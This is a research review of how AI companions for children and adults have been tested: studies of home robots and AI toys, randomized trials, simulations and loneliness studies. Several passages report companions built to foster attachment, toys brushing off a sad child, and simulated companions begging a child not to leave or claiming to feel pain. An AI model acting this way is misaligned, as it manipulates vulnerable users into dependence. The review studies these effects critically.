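At school, someone usually fetches the child and switches on the robot, while at home holidays, sports practice and other activities also take up the child's time. Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, lent a reading robot to families in the United States for four weeks of the summer. Fourteen children aged 10 to 12, all with little interest in science, completed the study. Two other families left early because of technical failures.

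The robot, a small wheeled machine called Misty with a screen for a face, came with 20 popular-science books. The child read aloud and every few pages showed it a printed tag, which prompted a comment that the researchers had written in advance. Some comments summarised the book, some complimented the child, and in others the robot talked about itself, for example by mentioning a road trip. The robot also kept a record of which books each child had read and recommended others.

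| Number of children (out of 14) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot at least a few times | 13 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Used it once | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Did not use it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Typically read for 15 minutes or more at a time | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The figures in the first three rows fall steadily, but those in the last row rise. By week 4 only ten children were still using the robot, and nine of them typically read for at least 15 minutes at a time. A developer could truthfully report that the share of active users having long sessions had risen from 43% to 90%. Part of that increase came from other children giving up, although the number having long sessions also rose.

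The robot may not have increased reading. According to their reading journals, nine of the 14 children read for at least 15 minutes at a time in the week before it arrived, and six of those nine read for more than 20. In the robot's first week, only two children read for more than 20 minutes at a time. Reading aloud and stopping for comments takes effort, so the robot may at first have shortened the sessions of children who had been happily reading alone. However, the journals and the robot's records may not be strictly comparable, and the study had no comparison group without a robot.

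Cagiltay and colleagues also interviewed the families every week and sorted the children into four groups. Six used the robot regularly throughout. Three changed how they used it, two stopped, and three had an interruption of at least a week.

Anyone relying only on the robot's records would have misunderstood the three children who changed how they used it. One boy appeared to be reading with the robot every day, but the researchers learned from the interviews that he had stopped reading aloud and showing it the tags. He switched it on and then read more or less by himself. Another used the robot about once a week, mostly on the day of his interview, which suggests that he was using it for the researchers. Each family also received $50 at the end, and three children said the money was part of their motivation. Without the interviews and the payment, use would probably have fallen faster.

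The two children who stopped using the robot had different reasons. A girl who liked the robot had run out of books that interested her. A boy liked the books but found that reading aloud slowed him down, so he carried on reading without the robot. If the aim was to get him reading about science, that was hardly a failure. His parent said that using the robot had gradually become "more of a chore" that needed regular reminders, and another parent noticed a similar loss of enthusiasm.

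The interruptions were mostly family holidays and visits to relatives. Two of the three children affected were fond of the robot and went back to it afterwards. The third was also away three days a week, had little interest in the robot's comments, and never settled into a routine. Use can therefore fall over four weeks because children are bored, busy or away, and only boredom is evidence of a novelty effect.

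The children who kept using the robot often had practical help. Some put it where they would see it every day or made reading to it part of their bedtime routine. Others had parents who reminded them. Many also liked its company. One girl said she could tell it was "really listening", and more than half of the families compared reading to it with reading to a pet, because it didn't judge or interrupt.

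None of this shows whether a robot at home can improve a child's life with other people. Cagiltay and colleagues mention one study that tested this, in which Scassellati and colleagues (2018) reported that children with autism made more eye contact and were better at starting and responding in conversations after a month with a robot at home. These outcomes are much closer than vocabulary scores to the benefits promised for AI companions, but children with autism may respond differently from other children to a robot designed to practise social skills with them.

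Nearly half of the children came to find the reading robot's compliments repetitive or "too positive", and some felt the same about its remarks on the books. A language model could have produced more varied comments, but reading aloud would have taken just as long, and families would still have been away in August.

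## How have AI companions for children been tested?

Most tests of AI companions for children have lasted between an afternoon and a few weeks, and some have involved no children. Six searches found only one randomized trial of an emotionally engaging AI with under-18s, and it lasted two weeks. None of the studies had a long follow-up. Three of the searches were of the preprint server arXiv and one was of the medical archive PubMed Central, all for work from 2025 onwards. The other two were general web searches. None of the six covered trial registries or therapy chatbots for teenagers, so a longer trial may exist.

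Researchers at the University of Cambridge also found few earlier studies of AI toys and young children. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, reports that they found seven, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys ran on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT). Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025.

### Watching children play

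The Cambridge team then filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio that holds spoken conversations, and interviewed each child and a parent afterwards. The children were aged 3 to 5 (Sim, *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*). According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, but it often misunderstood them. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

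One such exchange shows that the toy can respond badly to a sad child, but not how often it does so or whether the response still bothered the child an hour later. The children's affection is also hard to interpret, because three-year-olds hug ordinary teddy bears too, and no comparison group played with one. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said the children's reactions might simply reflect their vivid imaginations. The researchers worked on the project for a year, but the children did not play with the toy for that long.

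For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues held two sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11. In each session, small groups had 45 minutes to play with one of three Curio toys, suggest improvements and complete comic strips about AI toys. At first the children treated the toy as someone to get to know. They asked about its birthday and favourite number, and one girl hugged it when it said seven. But one boy complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The toy talked over the children, lost track of a story they had asked for, and switched off only when they said the exact phrase "go to sleep".

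Some children then teased the toy, banged it on the head or joked about throwing it in the ocean, and it stayed cheerful throughout. The results of a longer study are hard to predict from these sessions. A child who learned the toy's commands might come to enjoy it more, while another might stop playing with it altogether. Dangol and colleagues say that their sessions do not capture how play with AI toys develops over time. The children also belonged to a group that designs technology with researchers, so they may have been more willing than most children to criticise a toy.

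The comics suggest that children might stop using a companion for reasons other than boredom. In one, an AI toy reveals a child's secret to the family. A boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. A girl imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and telling it no more secrets. Children may not do what they draw, but if these two did, a researcher who assumed they had got bored would be wrong about why they stopped.

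In the workshop described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children designed and tested their own AI characters on a website called ToyTalk. The paper warns that the workshop was too short to show how children's relationships with a character might develop. The evidence came mainly from the children's settings and conversation logs, which record what a child asked for but not what the child thought the character was.

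### A week at home

Home studies are more realistic, but those so far have been brief. *ELLA* (2026) tested a robot that uses generative AI to tell young children stories and teach them new words. Over eight days, children used it on an average of 5.9 days, with a range of two to eight, for about 1.4 hours in total. Parents mostly blamed a lack of time for the missed days. Eight of nine children said they liked or loved the robot.

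The study also recorded which of its target words each child had learned by the end. This is a better measure of benefit than whether children liked the robot, but to attribute the learning to the robot, researchers would need to know how many of those words similar children learn in eight days without it. In the older robot studies, children's interest often fell only in the second week or later, so even enthusiastic use for eight days is weak evidence of how much children would use the robot in a second month.

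*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that children often formed a bond with a robot during a one-week stay, and that its departure might upset them. This is an ethical problem, and it also complicates measurement. Researchers who ask about loneliness the day after taking a companion away may mostly measure how much the child misses it, but if they wait six months, they won't detect any brief distress.

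The same study found that whether families kept using the robot depended more on whether it fitted their routines than on the novelty of its features. An activity for the morning rush worked well because families were already reminding children what to do then.

### A randomized trial with two versions of a robot

The one randomized trial tested whether a robot needs to claim feelings to teach children about their own. Wright, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, recruited 52 children aged 9 and 10 from three Chicago schools. Two groups had four one-to-one lessons over two weeks with a small robot that used Google's Gemini model to converse. The lessons taught a four-step method for solving problems with other people: name the problem, think of solutions, explore what might happen, and pick one. A third group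 had no extra lessons.

For one group, the robot behaved in ways that invite a bond (relationship-seeking behaviour). It talked about its friends, expressed emotions and presented the practice problems as things that had happened to it. For the other group, the same robot said it had no friends or feelings and presented the problems as hypothetical. The table shows the children's average scores on a nine-point test of the lesson material.

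| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that claimed feelings | 5.7 | 7.2 | +1.5 |
| Robot that denied feelings | 4.7 | 6.9 | +2.2 |
| No extra lessons | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.5 |

Both robot groups improved more than the children who had no extra lessons. That is decent evidence that the lessons worked, but not that the robot was needed, since a student teacher or a workbook might have done as well. The test also covered what the lessons had taught. Neither the children's nor their teachers' ratings of the children's broader social and emotional skills changed significantly, although fewer than half of the children had complete teacher ratings. Wright and colleagues think two weeks was probably too short for the broader skills to develop.

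The main statistical comparison is less reliable than the table. It used "normalized gain", which divides each child's improvement by the most that child could have improved. A one-point rise from 4 to 5 therefore counts as +0.2, while a one-point drop from 8 to 7 counts as -1. The comparison group averaged -0.21 on this measure even though its average score rose. A few high scorers whose scores fell could have made the robots' advantage look larger than it was.

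The comparison between the two robots is more useful for judging companions. The two were equally new to the children, so novelty can't easily explain a difference between them. The robot that claimed to have feelings had no detectable advantage. The children did not learn more from it, feel closer to it, enjoy it more or tell it more about themselves.

Wright and colleagues report that the two groups' learning gains were statistically equivalent to within 0.5 SD. However, their published figures match a margin of 0.5 on the normalized-gain scale, which is about 1.2 SD. The comparison included only 32 children. Its results make it unlikely that the companion's claims to have feelings helped learning much, but they don't rule out that these claims harmed it considerably.

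The children's conversations with the robot offer a hint of such harm. In the third and fourth lessons, children talking to the robot without feelings used the lesson's ideas more often, scoring 0.72 per utterance against 0.49 in the third lesson and 0.79 against 0.47 in the fourth. The first two lessons showed no clear difference, so a study of one or two sessions would have missed it. The later difference may have come from the lessons' content rather than growing familiarity with the robot. In the later lessons, children had to judge possible solutions, and Wright and colleagues suggest that some may have avoided criticising a robot that seemed to have feelings.

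The children took the final test at the end of the two weeks, and the researchers say further work is needed to find out whether the gains last.

### The maker's studies of Moxie

The longest period of contact in any of these studies was six weeks, in a spring 2019 study of Moxie, a talking robot designed to help children develop social and emotional skills. *The Science Behind Moxie*, from the robot's maker, Embodied, describes how 12 children used the robot three times a week for 15 minutes at a time, a total of four and a half hours each. The company's occupational therapist assessed them before and after and reported improvements. The version of the robot they used predates current chatbots.

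In a second study, 51 families with children aged 5 to 10 had Moxie at home for a month, and parents rated their children's social skills and behaviour. Social skills improved at least a little in 71% of the children, and by five points or more in 50%. Embodied has since advertised that regular play with Moxie "has been shown to improve social skills by 71%", which confuses the share of children who improved with the size of the improvement.

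Even the correct figure is weak evidence. If the ratings had varied at random, about half the children would have appeared to improve. The ratings came from parents who had volunteered to try a robot they hoped would help, and who knew their child was using it. Children whose parents signed up during a difficult period might have improved without the robot.

Embodied could have partly checked for this. Parents completed the questionnaires a month before the robot arrived, just before it arrived, and after a month of use. Any change before the robot arrived could not have been due to it. If 60% of the children had improved in that month, the 71% would look much less impressive. But the company's summary reports only the change after Moxie arrived and describes no comparison group. It acknowledges that the studies were small and preliminary.

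A third study, with 17 children in hospital, tested whether staff could set up and run the Moxie robot there. They could, and all the parents said they would recommend it to a friend. These results are useful to a hospital considering buying the robot, but they do not show that it made the children less anxious or lonely.

### First impressions, assessments and benchmarks

Some studies that seem to test companions were designed to answer other questions. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two chatbot conversations in random order, one in a warm, "relational" style and the other in a "transparent" style that was more open about the chatbot being a machine. They rated each for trust, closeness and helpfulness in a survey that took about 15 minutes. The relational style appealed to them, especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable.

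This shows which chatbot teenagers might choose, but not whether it would be better for them or whether they would still prefer it after a month. In the Chicago trial, younger children talked to the robot, and the version with feelings was no more appealing to them. The ages and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but young people who prefer a style when they read it may not prefer it in conversation.

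*A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot can help find out how a child is feeling. Forty children aged 8 to 13 each had three video calls with a Nao robot over three to six weeks, with each call lasting 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers used a standard mood questionnaire to sort the children into low, medium and high wellbeing, and examined whether the robot sessions distinguished between the groups. They concluded that online sessions can be effective for assessing wellbeing.

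The study tested the robot as a way to measure children's wellbeing, not as a treatment. A robot could be good at identifying unhappy children without making them any happier. The children's opinions of the robot stayed the same or improved over the three sessions, which is mildly encouraging about habituation, but the sessions were at least a week apart, which left plenty of time for the robot to become interesting again. The assessment distinguished levels of wellbeing in both boys and girls in the first session but only in boys in the second, so anyone planning to measure children every month would need to check that it keeps working.

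Technical evaluations score the AI's responses, not the child's outcomes. In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a robot companion based on attachment theory, which holds that children explore more confidently when they have a dependable source of comfort. They recorded 128 children aged 2 to 10 with their caregivers, cut the recordings into short clips, and used expert judgements of the clips to build a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The tasks include recognising a child's emotion, comforting a child in distress and remembering earlier interactions. DinoCompanion scored 57%, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% for GPT-4o.

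Those 128 children supplied material for the test, but they did not live with the robot in a trial of whether it made them more secure. The benchmark can show that a system chooses responses that experts approve of, which is worth knowing before giving it to a child. But an approved response may not comfort a particular child, and one that works at first may irritate the child after many repetitions.

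Product testing has a similar limit. Common Sense Media tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts set to ages between 6 and 13, and concluded that they create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. Testers using such accounts can establish, for example, that a toy says it misses its owner, but not whether a child becomes attached as a result.

### Simulating a month with a companion

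Researchers can't ethically have a child use a companion for a month to see what harm it might do. One alternative is to have another AI play the child. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) did this, but kept each conversation to five turns to limit the computation required. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, extended the idea to 30 simulated days, using a framework named Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ) after its three parts.

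Theater sets up the story. It gives the simulated user an age, a background and a high, moderate or low level of psychological vulnerability, and presents the AI being tested as a suitable product, such as a toy called Bobo for ages 3 to 6. Each day it writes three possible scenes, drawing on everyday events and situations designed to provoke a mistake. It summarises each day's conversation so that the user and the companion can remember it later.

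Stage simulates the user, representing the child's state of mind as a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety or craving for attachment. One language model turns those numbers into private thoughts, and another uses the thoughts to write what the child says, for up to seven turns a day. At the end of the day, a "director" model reads the conversation, adjusts each number by at most 0.2, and selects the next scene partly at random. For example, if separation anxiety is at 0.5 and the companion begs the child not to leave, the director might raise that number to 0.6, and the simulated child would be clingier the next morning.

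Judge, which uses GPT-4.1, scores each day's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a small child asks whether the toy feels pain, a companion gets 0 for claiming to be hurt and possibly dying, and 4 for kindly explaining the difference between machines and living things. When a day scores 0 or 1, Judge searches for the earlier reply that led to the failure and takes a point off the days it links to that failure. This can catch a reply that seemed harmless at the time, but reviewing replies after the outcome is known may also turn up warning signs that were not really there.

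Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 kinds of risk at three levels of vulnerability, for a total of 432 simulated relationships and 12,960 simulated days. A quarter of the relationships involved adults aged 19 to 29. The models handled obvious dangers better than subtle ones. Their average scores were above 3.1 for behavioural safety but about 2.6 for cognitive trust, which includes not encouraging a child to treat the AI as an authority on everything. When simulated adolescents tested the limits of intimacy, all six models did worst with the moderately vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that hints of it do not. A developer could use findings like these to improve a product before any child uses it.

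Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety. Their main evidence is the share of simulated relationships whose average score so far was at least as high as their score on day 1. That share fell over roughly the first 20 days and then barely changed. By day 30 it averaged 47% across the six models.

But the share could fall like this even if the models' behaviour never changed. Suppose a model scores 4 on half of its days and 3 on the other half, at random. In relationships that start with a 4, the first 3 pulls the average permanently below the starting score, while in those that start with a 3 the average can never fall below it, so the share would drop from 100% to about 50% within a week. Comparing the average score on day 1 with the average on day 30 would better test whether companions become less safe as a relationship develops.

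Long simulations are still useful for finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply on 2% of days, a one-day test has a 2% chance of catching it, while a 30-day test has about a 45% chance. Families face this risk over months of use, so testers have good reason to run long conversations even if the model is no worse on day 30 than on day 1.

These simulations cannot establish benefit or harm to real children, because the researchers and their language models determine how a simulated child reacts. If the child's separation anxiety rises after a clingy reply, that is because the director model raised it. Three experts independently scored 100 of the episodes and mostly agreed with Judge, which supports its ratings of the companion's replies. Their agreement does not show that a real six-year-old would have said the same things as the simulated one, or felt any different afterwards.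 Shen and colleagues present TSJ as a way to evaluate AI systems, and say it is not a proxy for exposing real users to potentially unsafe interactions.

The simulation is especially uninformative about novelty because its children come back every day for 30 days, whereas real children lose interest, go on holiday or leave the toy in the playroom. A companion that real children would abandon in a week could therefore look either dangerous or successful after a simulated month.

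### What remains unstudied

In August 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, published a research agenda on children's relationships with AI. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, list five gaps:

- how families and educators experience AI, and how it may already be changing children's relationships with parents, siblings, friends and teachers
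- how these experiences differ across social, cultural and language groups, and for disabled children
- how young children understand AI, and when and why they trust it
- how attachments to conversational AI form and change over time
- which design features strengthen human relationships instead of replacing them

Brief studies can make progress on the third, because a researcher can test in one session whether a child believes a toy over a teacher. The fourth requires seeing the same children repeatedly. The fifth requires comparing designs, as in the Chicago study, but measuring outcomes such as time with friends as well as lesson test scores.

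Shah and Murphy-Reuter also cite a review by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, in which only 5.26% of publications on children and AI explored its effects on relationships and attachment. The lab reviewed just over 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the percentage represents only about two documents, and it reflects what organisations write about more than what scientists have studied. Spichak quotes Goodacre as saying that the technology is moving quickly and "the research really needs to catch up".

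The table gives the strongest claim that each type of study could support if researchers carried it out well.

| Type of study | Example | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observed play | Cambridge; Dangol and colleagues | Some children respond to the toy in these ways at first, and it can fail them in these ways |
| About a week at home | *ELLA* | Families can fit the product into that week, and children like it so far |
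| Reading sample conversations | *I am here for you* | Teenagers prefer one style of chatbot on first impression |
| Before-and-after ratings, no comparison group | Embodied | Parents' ratings rose while the child had the robot, for whatever reason |
| Robot-led assessment | Abbasi and colleagues | Sessions with a robot can help identify children with lower wellbeing |
| Benchmark or product test | Wang and colleagues; Common Sense Media | The AI responds well or badly to particular situations |
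| Long simulation | Shen and colleagues | The AI makes certain mistakes over many conversations with a simulated user |
| Two-week randomized trial | Wright and colleagues | Extra lessons with the robot improved children's grasp of the material by the end of the trial |

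## What do longer studies of adults with AI companions show?

Studies of AI companions have been longer and larger in adults than in children. Adults often feel less lonely for a while after a conversation, but a friendly AI loses some of its appeal within weeks. Most trials lasting two to four weeks have found no improvement in loneliness or well-being relative to comparison groups. Observational research over a year links continued use with slightly lower well-being, though it can't show which causes which.

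### A week of relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best short-term evidence of benefit. In one of its experiments, adults chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after each chat. A randomly assigned comparison group didn't chat and answered the loneliness questions once a day.

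Loneliness fell during the conversations on every day of the week, from an average of 36.6 points to 30.7, or about 0.2 SD. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly the same size on the other six. That could be a small novelty effect, but most of the relief continued after the first day. After chatting, users were also about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

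The relief showed little sign of lasting until the next day. Users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 points just before their daily chat, while the comparison group, which had no chatbot, averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Both groups became less lonely over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring, which would be a form of the Hawthorne effect.

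More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14%), perhaps because each session took about 20 minutes instead of under two. The main analysis included only people who completed all seven days, but the results were similar when the researchers added the dropouts.

In another of their experiments, 15 minutes with a companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a businesslike assistant. A chatbot that would discuss only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no difference. Every group used a chatbot running on the same model, so the novelty of chatting to an AI can't explain the companion's advantage. Some of the advantage could still be an expectancy effect, since people talking to a caring chatbot can easily guess its intended effect on them.

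De Freitas and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a companion can comfort an adult at the time of use, and that the effect is still present after a week of use. They say the effect of much longer use on loneliness remains an open question.

### Turning an AI's warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of how warm an AI was and how often people talked to it. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

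In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a language model with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, from cold and formal to very warm. They set the level by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the pattern makes the model more likely to joke, claim to have feelings and express a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it makes the model more distant.

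People were also randomly assigned to talk about personal matters or debate British government policy, and to use an AI that did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones over the four weeks. All scores except those for health are on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Average lead of the warmer AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
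| How engaging it was | 7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points | Faded with the warmer AI |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with the warmer AI |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with the warmer AI |
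| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (not significant) | Measured only at the start and end |

A researcher who stopped after the first conversation would have overestimated the warmer AI's later lead in engagement almost threefold. The lead shrank as people got used to both AIs. Ratings of the warmer AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the 19 sessions after the first, while ratings of the colder one rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points in total. Boredom with the warmer AI therefore accounts for only about half of the change.

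Personal conversations followed a similar course. They started out 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, but averaged over the month they had no significant lead, and people found them less helpful. The AI's memory of earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, so memory alone may not hold a child's interest in a companion.

A moderately warm version engaged people most, and the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a little over half the dose of warmth that people liked best.

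The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into a score for emotional health, and questions about loneliness and social connections into a score for social health. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a benefit from the warmer AI larger than about 0.05 SD for emotional health or 0.10 SD for social health. Prior loneliness can't explain the lack of a larger benefit, because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the AI. Dropout is also an unlikely explanation, since 91% of those who started completed the final session, and the completion rate didn't differ significantly between the groups.

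The four-week trial found that warmth added nothing to health, but it could not show whether talking to an AI had any effect, because everyone in the trial did so. To help answer this, Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with those in the single-conversation trial. People who had spent the month on personal topics had about the same emotional health as those who had talked once, while those who had debated policy had slightly better emotional health. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

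In the four-week trial, which assigned conversation topics at random, people who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. This difference is tiny, and it may reflect a slight benefit from debating policy every day rather than harm from discussing personal matters.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Someone with a gambling problem may feel a strong urge to gamble long after it has stopped being much fun.

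Kirk and colleagues believe they found a mild version of this. People came to find the warmer AI less engaging, yet each Friday they were sadder that the week's conversations were over. By the end, those who had used a warmer version were about 6 points out of 100 more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no significant effect on this intention a month later. Because the AI's warmth was assigned at random, it caused these differences between the warmer and colder versions.

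The growth in sadness is harder to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. They may have been reacting to the farewell rather than growing steadily more attached all month. The Japanese schoolchildren who returned to their classroom robot once they heard it was leaving may have felt something similar.

The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. That may reflect attachment, but it could also be ordinary politeness, since people more readily say goodbye to someone they have known for a month than to someone they just met. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely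 to say goodbye to the warmer versions of the AI than to the colder ones.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend and found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warmer AI instead of a colder one. The estimate is one more for every 11 when the warmer AI is used for personal conversations and the colder one for policy debates.

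The researchers sorted people only by the direction of their trends, so the 23% would include someone who enjoyed the AI very slightly less and missed it very slightly more. It does not mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent. Sadness in the last week also affected the trends, but people in every group faced the same farewell, so the randomized comparison between versions is more informative than the 23%.

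### What people do when nobody pays them

Kirk and colleagues paid participants, so their low dropout rate is weak evidence of how long people would have kept talking to the AI by choice. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, checked what happened after payments ended. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days.

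During the study, both groups did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, encouraged by reminders and bonuses. Four weeks after it ended, the researchers asked whether people had continued. Of the 65 who answered in each group, 40 had kept playing the word games after the study, but only 14 had kept using Replika. By the four-week follow-up, 26 were still playing the games and six were still using Replika.

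When people were not paid to use Replika, it held their interest less well than a crossword did. A trial that counted only how often participants used it would have suggested almost perfect enthusiasm for three weeks.

At the end of the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured by a questionnaire on people's friendships, sense of belonging and satisfaction with their social lives. Both groups had a daily activity and regular contact with the researchers, so the comparison is fair. But the study was too small to detect a modest benefit, because with 155 people completing it, a difference had to reach about 0.32 SD to be statistically significant. Dropout probably didn't hide a large effect, since 12 people left the Replika group and 16 left the other group.

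The groups did differ in one way at first. After one week and again after two, Replika users expressed a stronger desire than game players for company, support or someone to talk to, but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. A two-week study would have reported that companions make people want more contact. Supporters might see that as encouragement to make friends, and critics as a sign of unmet need.

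Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships. This is a correlation, and these people's scores on the social health questionnaire did not differ in the same way. Some of them may have been more positive about Replika in general.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT, and other trials

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger trial, but it can't show whether talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness, because every participant was assigned to use one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness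 fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain that.

The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reported small advantages for the voice versions, including less loneliness. A later revision found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. There was good reason to doubt the earlier result, because the analysis adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version had itself affected. Daily use ranged from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Once researchers adjust for something the treatment has changed, they are no longer comparing groups that differ only by chance.

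Newspapers and later papers have paid more attention to another finding, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. These associations were small. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, so prior loneliness is not the whole explanation. But participants chose how much extra time to spend with ChatGPT. Someone who broke up with a partner in week 2 might talk to it more and also finish the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped.

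A shorter trial with a more useful comparison randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

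This suggests that the benefit came from contact with a person, and that a friendly reply every day is not enough. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered anything from one day to the next. It adds that two people starting at the same university might become real friends, which no chatbot could match.

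Some of the evidence is positive. The same paper describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who did not get it. That comparison cannot separate the app's effect from the benefit of getting something new, and an app designed to support well-being may help more than one designed for company. By contrast, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, whose findings suggest that chatbot conversations can be pleasant and still leave people lonelier.

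### A dip in the second week

Some users come to like a chatbot again after an early disappointment. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI to talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants had earlier rated their own companion on 22 measures, and they rated the new chatbot on the same measures after each session. The table shows how many scale points lower the new chatbot scored than their own companion on four of these measures.

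| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

People liked the new chatbot at first, partly because they seem to have carried over their feelings about their own companion. Its ratings dropped in week 2 and recovered from week 3. Had the study lasted only two weeks, researchers would have concluded that people were losing interest. The curve resembles the one that Rodrigues and colleagues found with their programming game, and it could be a familiarization effect, since the chatbot had more past conversations to draw on each week.

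Dropout could also explain the recovery, since only 84 of the 110 people were left by week 4 and those who quit may have been the ones who disliked the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that repeated conversations caused the recovery. Hwang and colleagues project that most of the gaps would close within five to eight sessions, but this projection extends a curve beyond the four weeks they observed. All their participants already used companions, so they had shown that they liked this kind of chatbot.

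An older chatbot, Mitsuku, did worse with a more general group. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with it over three weeks. As time went on, the participants felt less drawn to the chatbot and told it less about themselves.

### Does time with a companion replace time with people?

Displacement means that time with an AI replaces time with other people or other activities. Through displacement, a companion could comfort someone every evening and still leave them lonelier over a year. Short trials would struggle to detect this because they assign only 5 to 15 minutes of conversation a day, which is unlikely to replace many friendships. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot socially became more attached to it, but also came to like spending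 time with others more.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, who used it as much as they wished, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Everyone had used the platform for more than a month when the study began, and about half had used it for more than a year. Most of the initial novelty had probably worn off by then, and the sample excluded anyone who had tried Character.AI for a week and given up.

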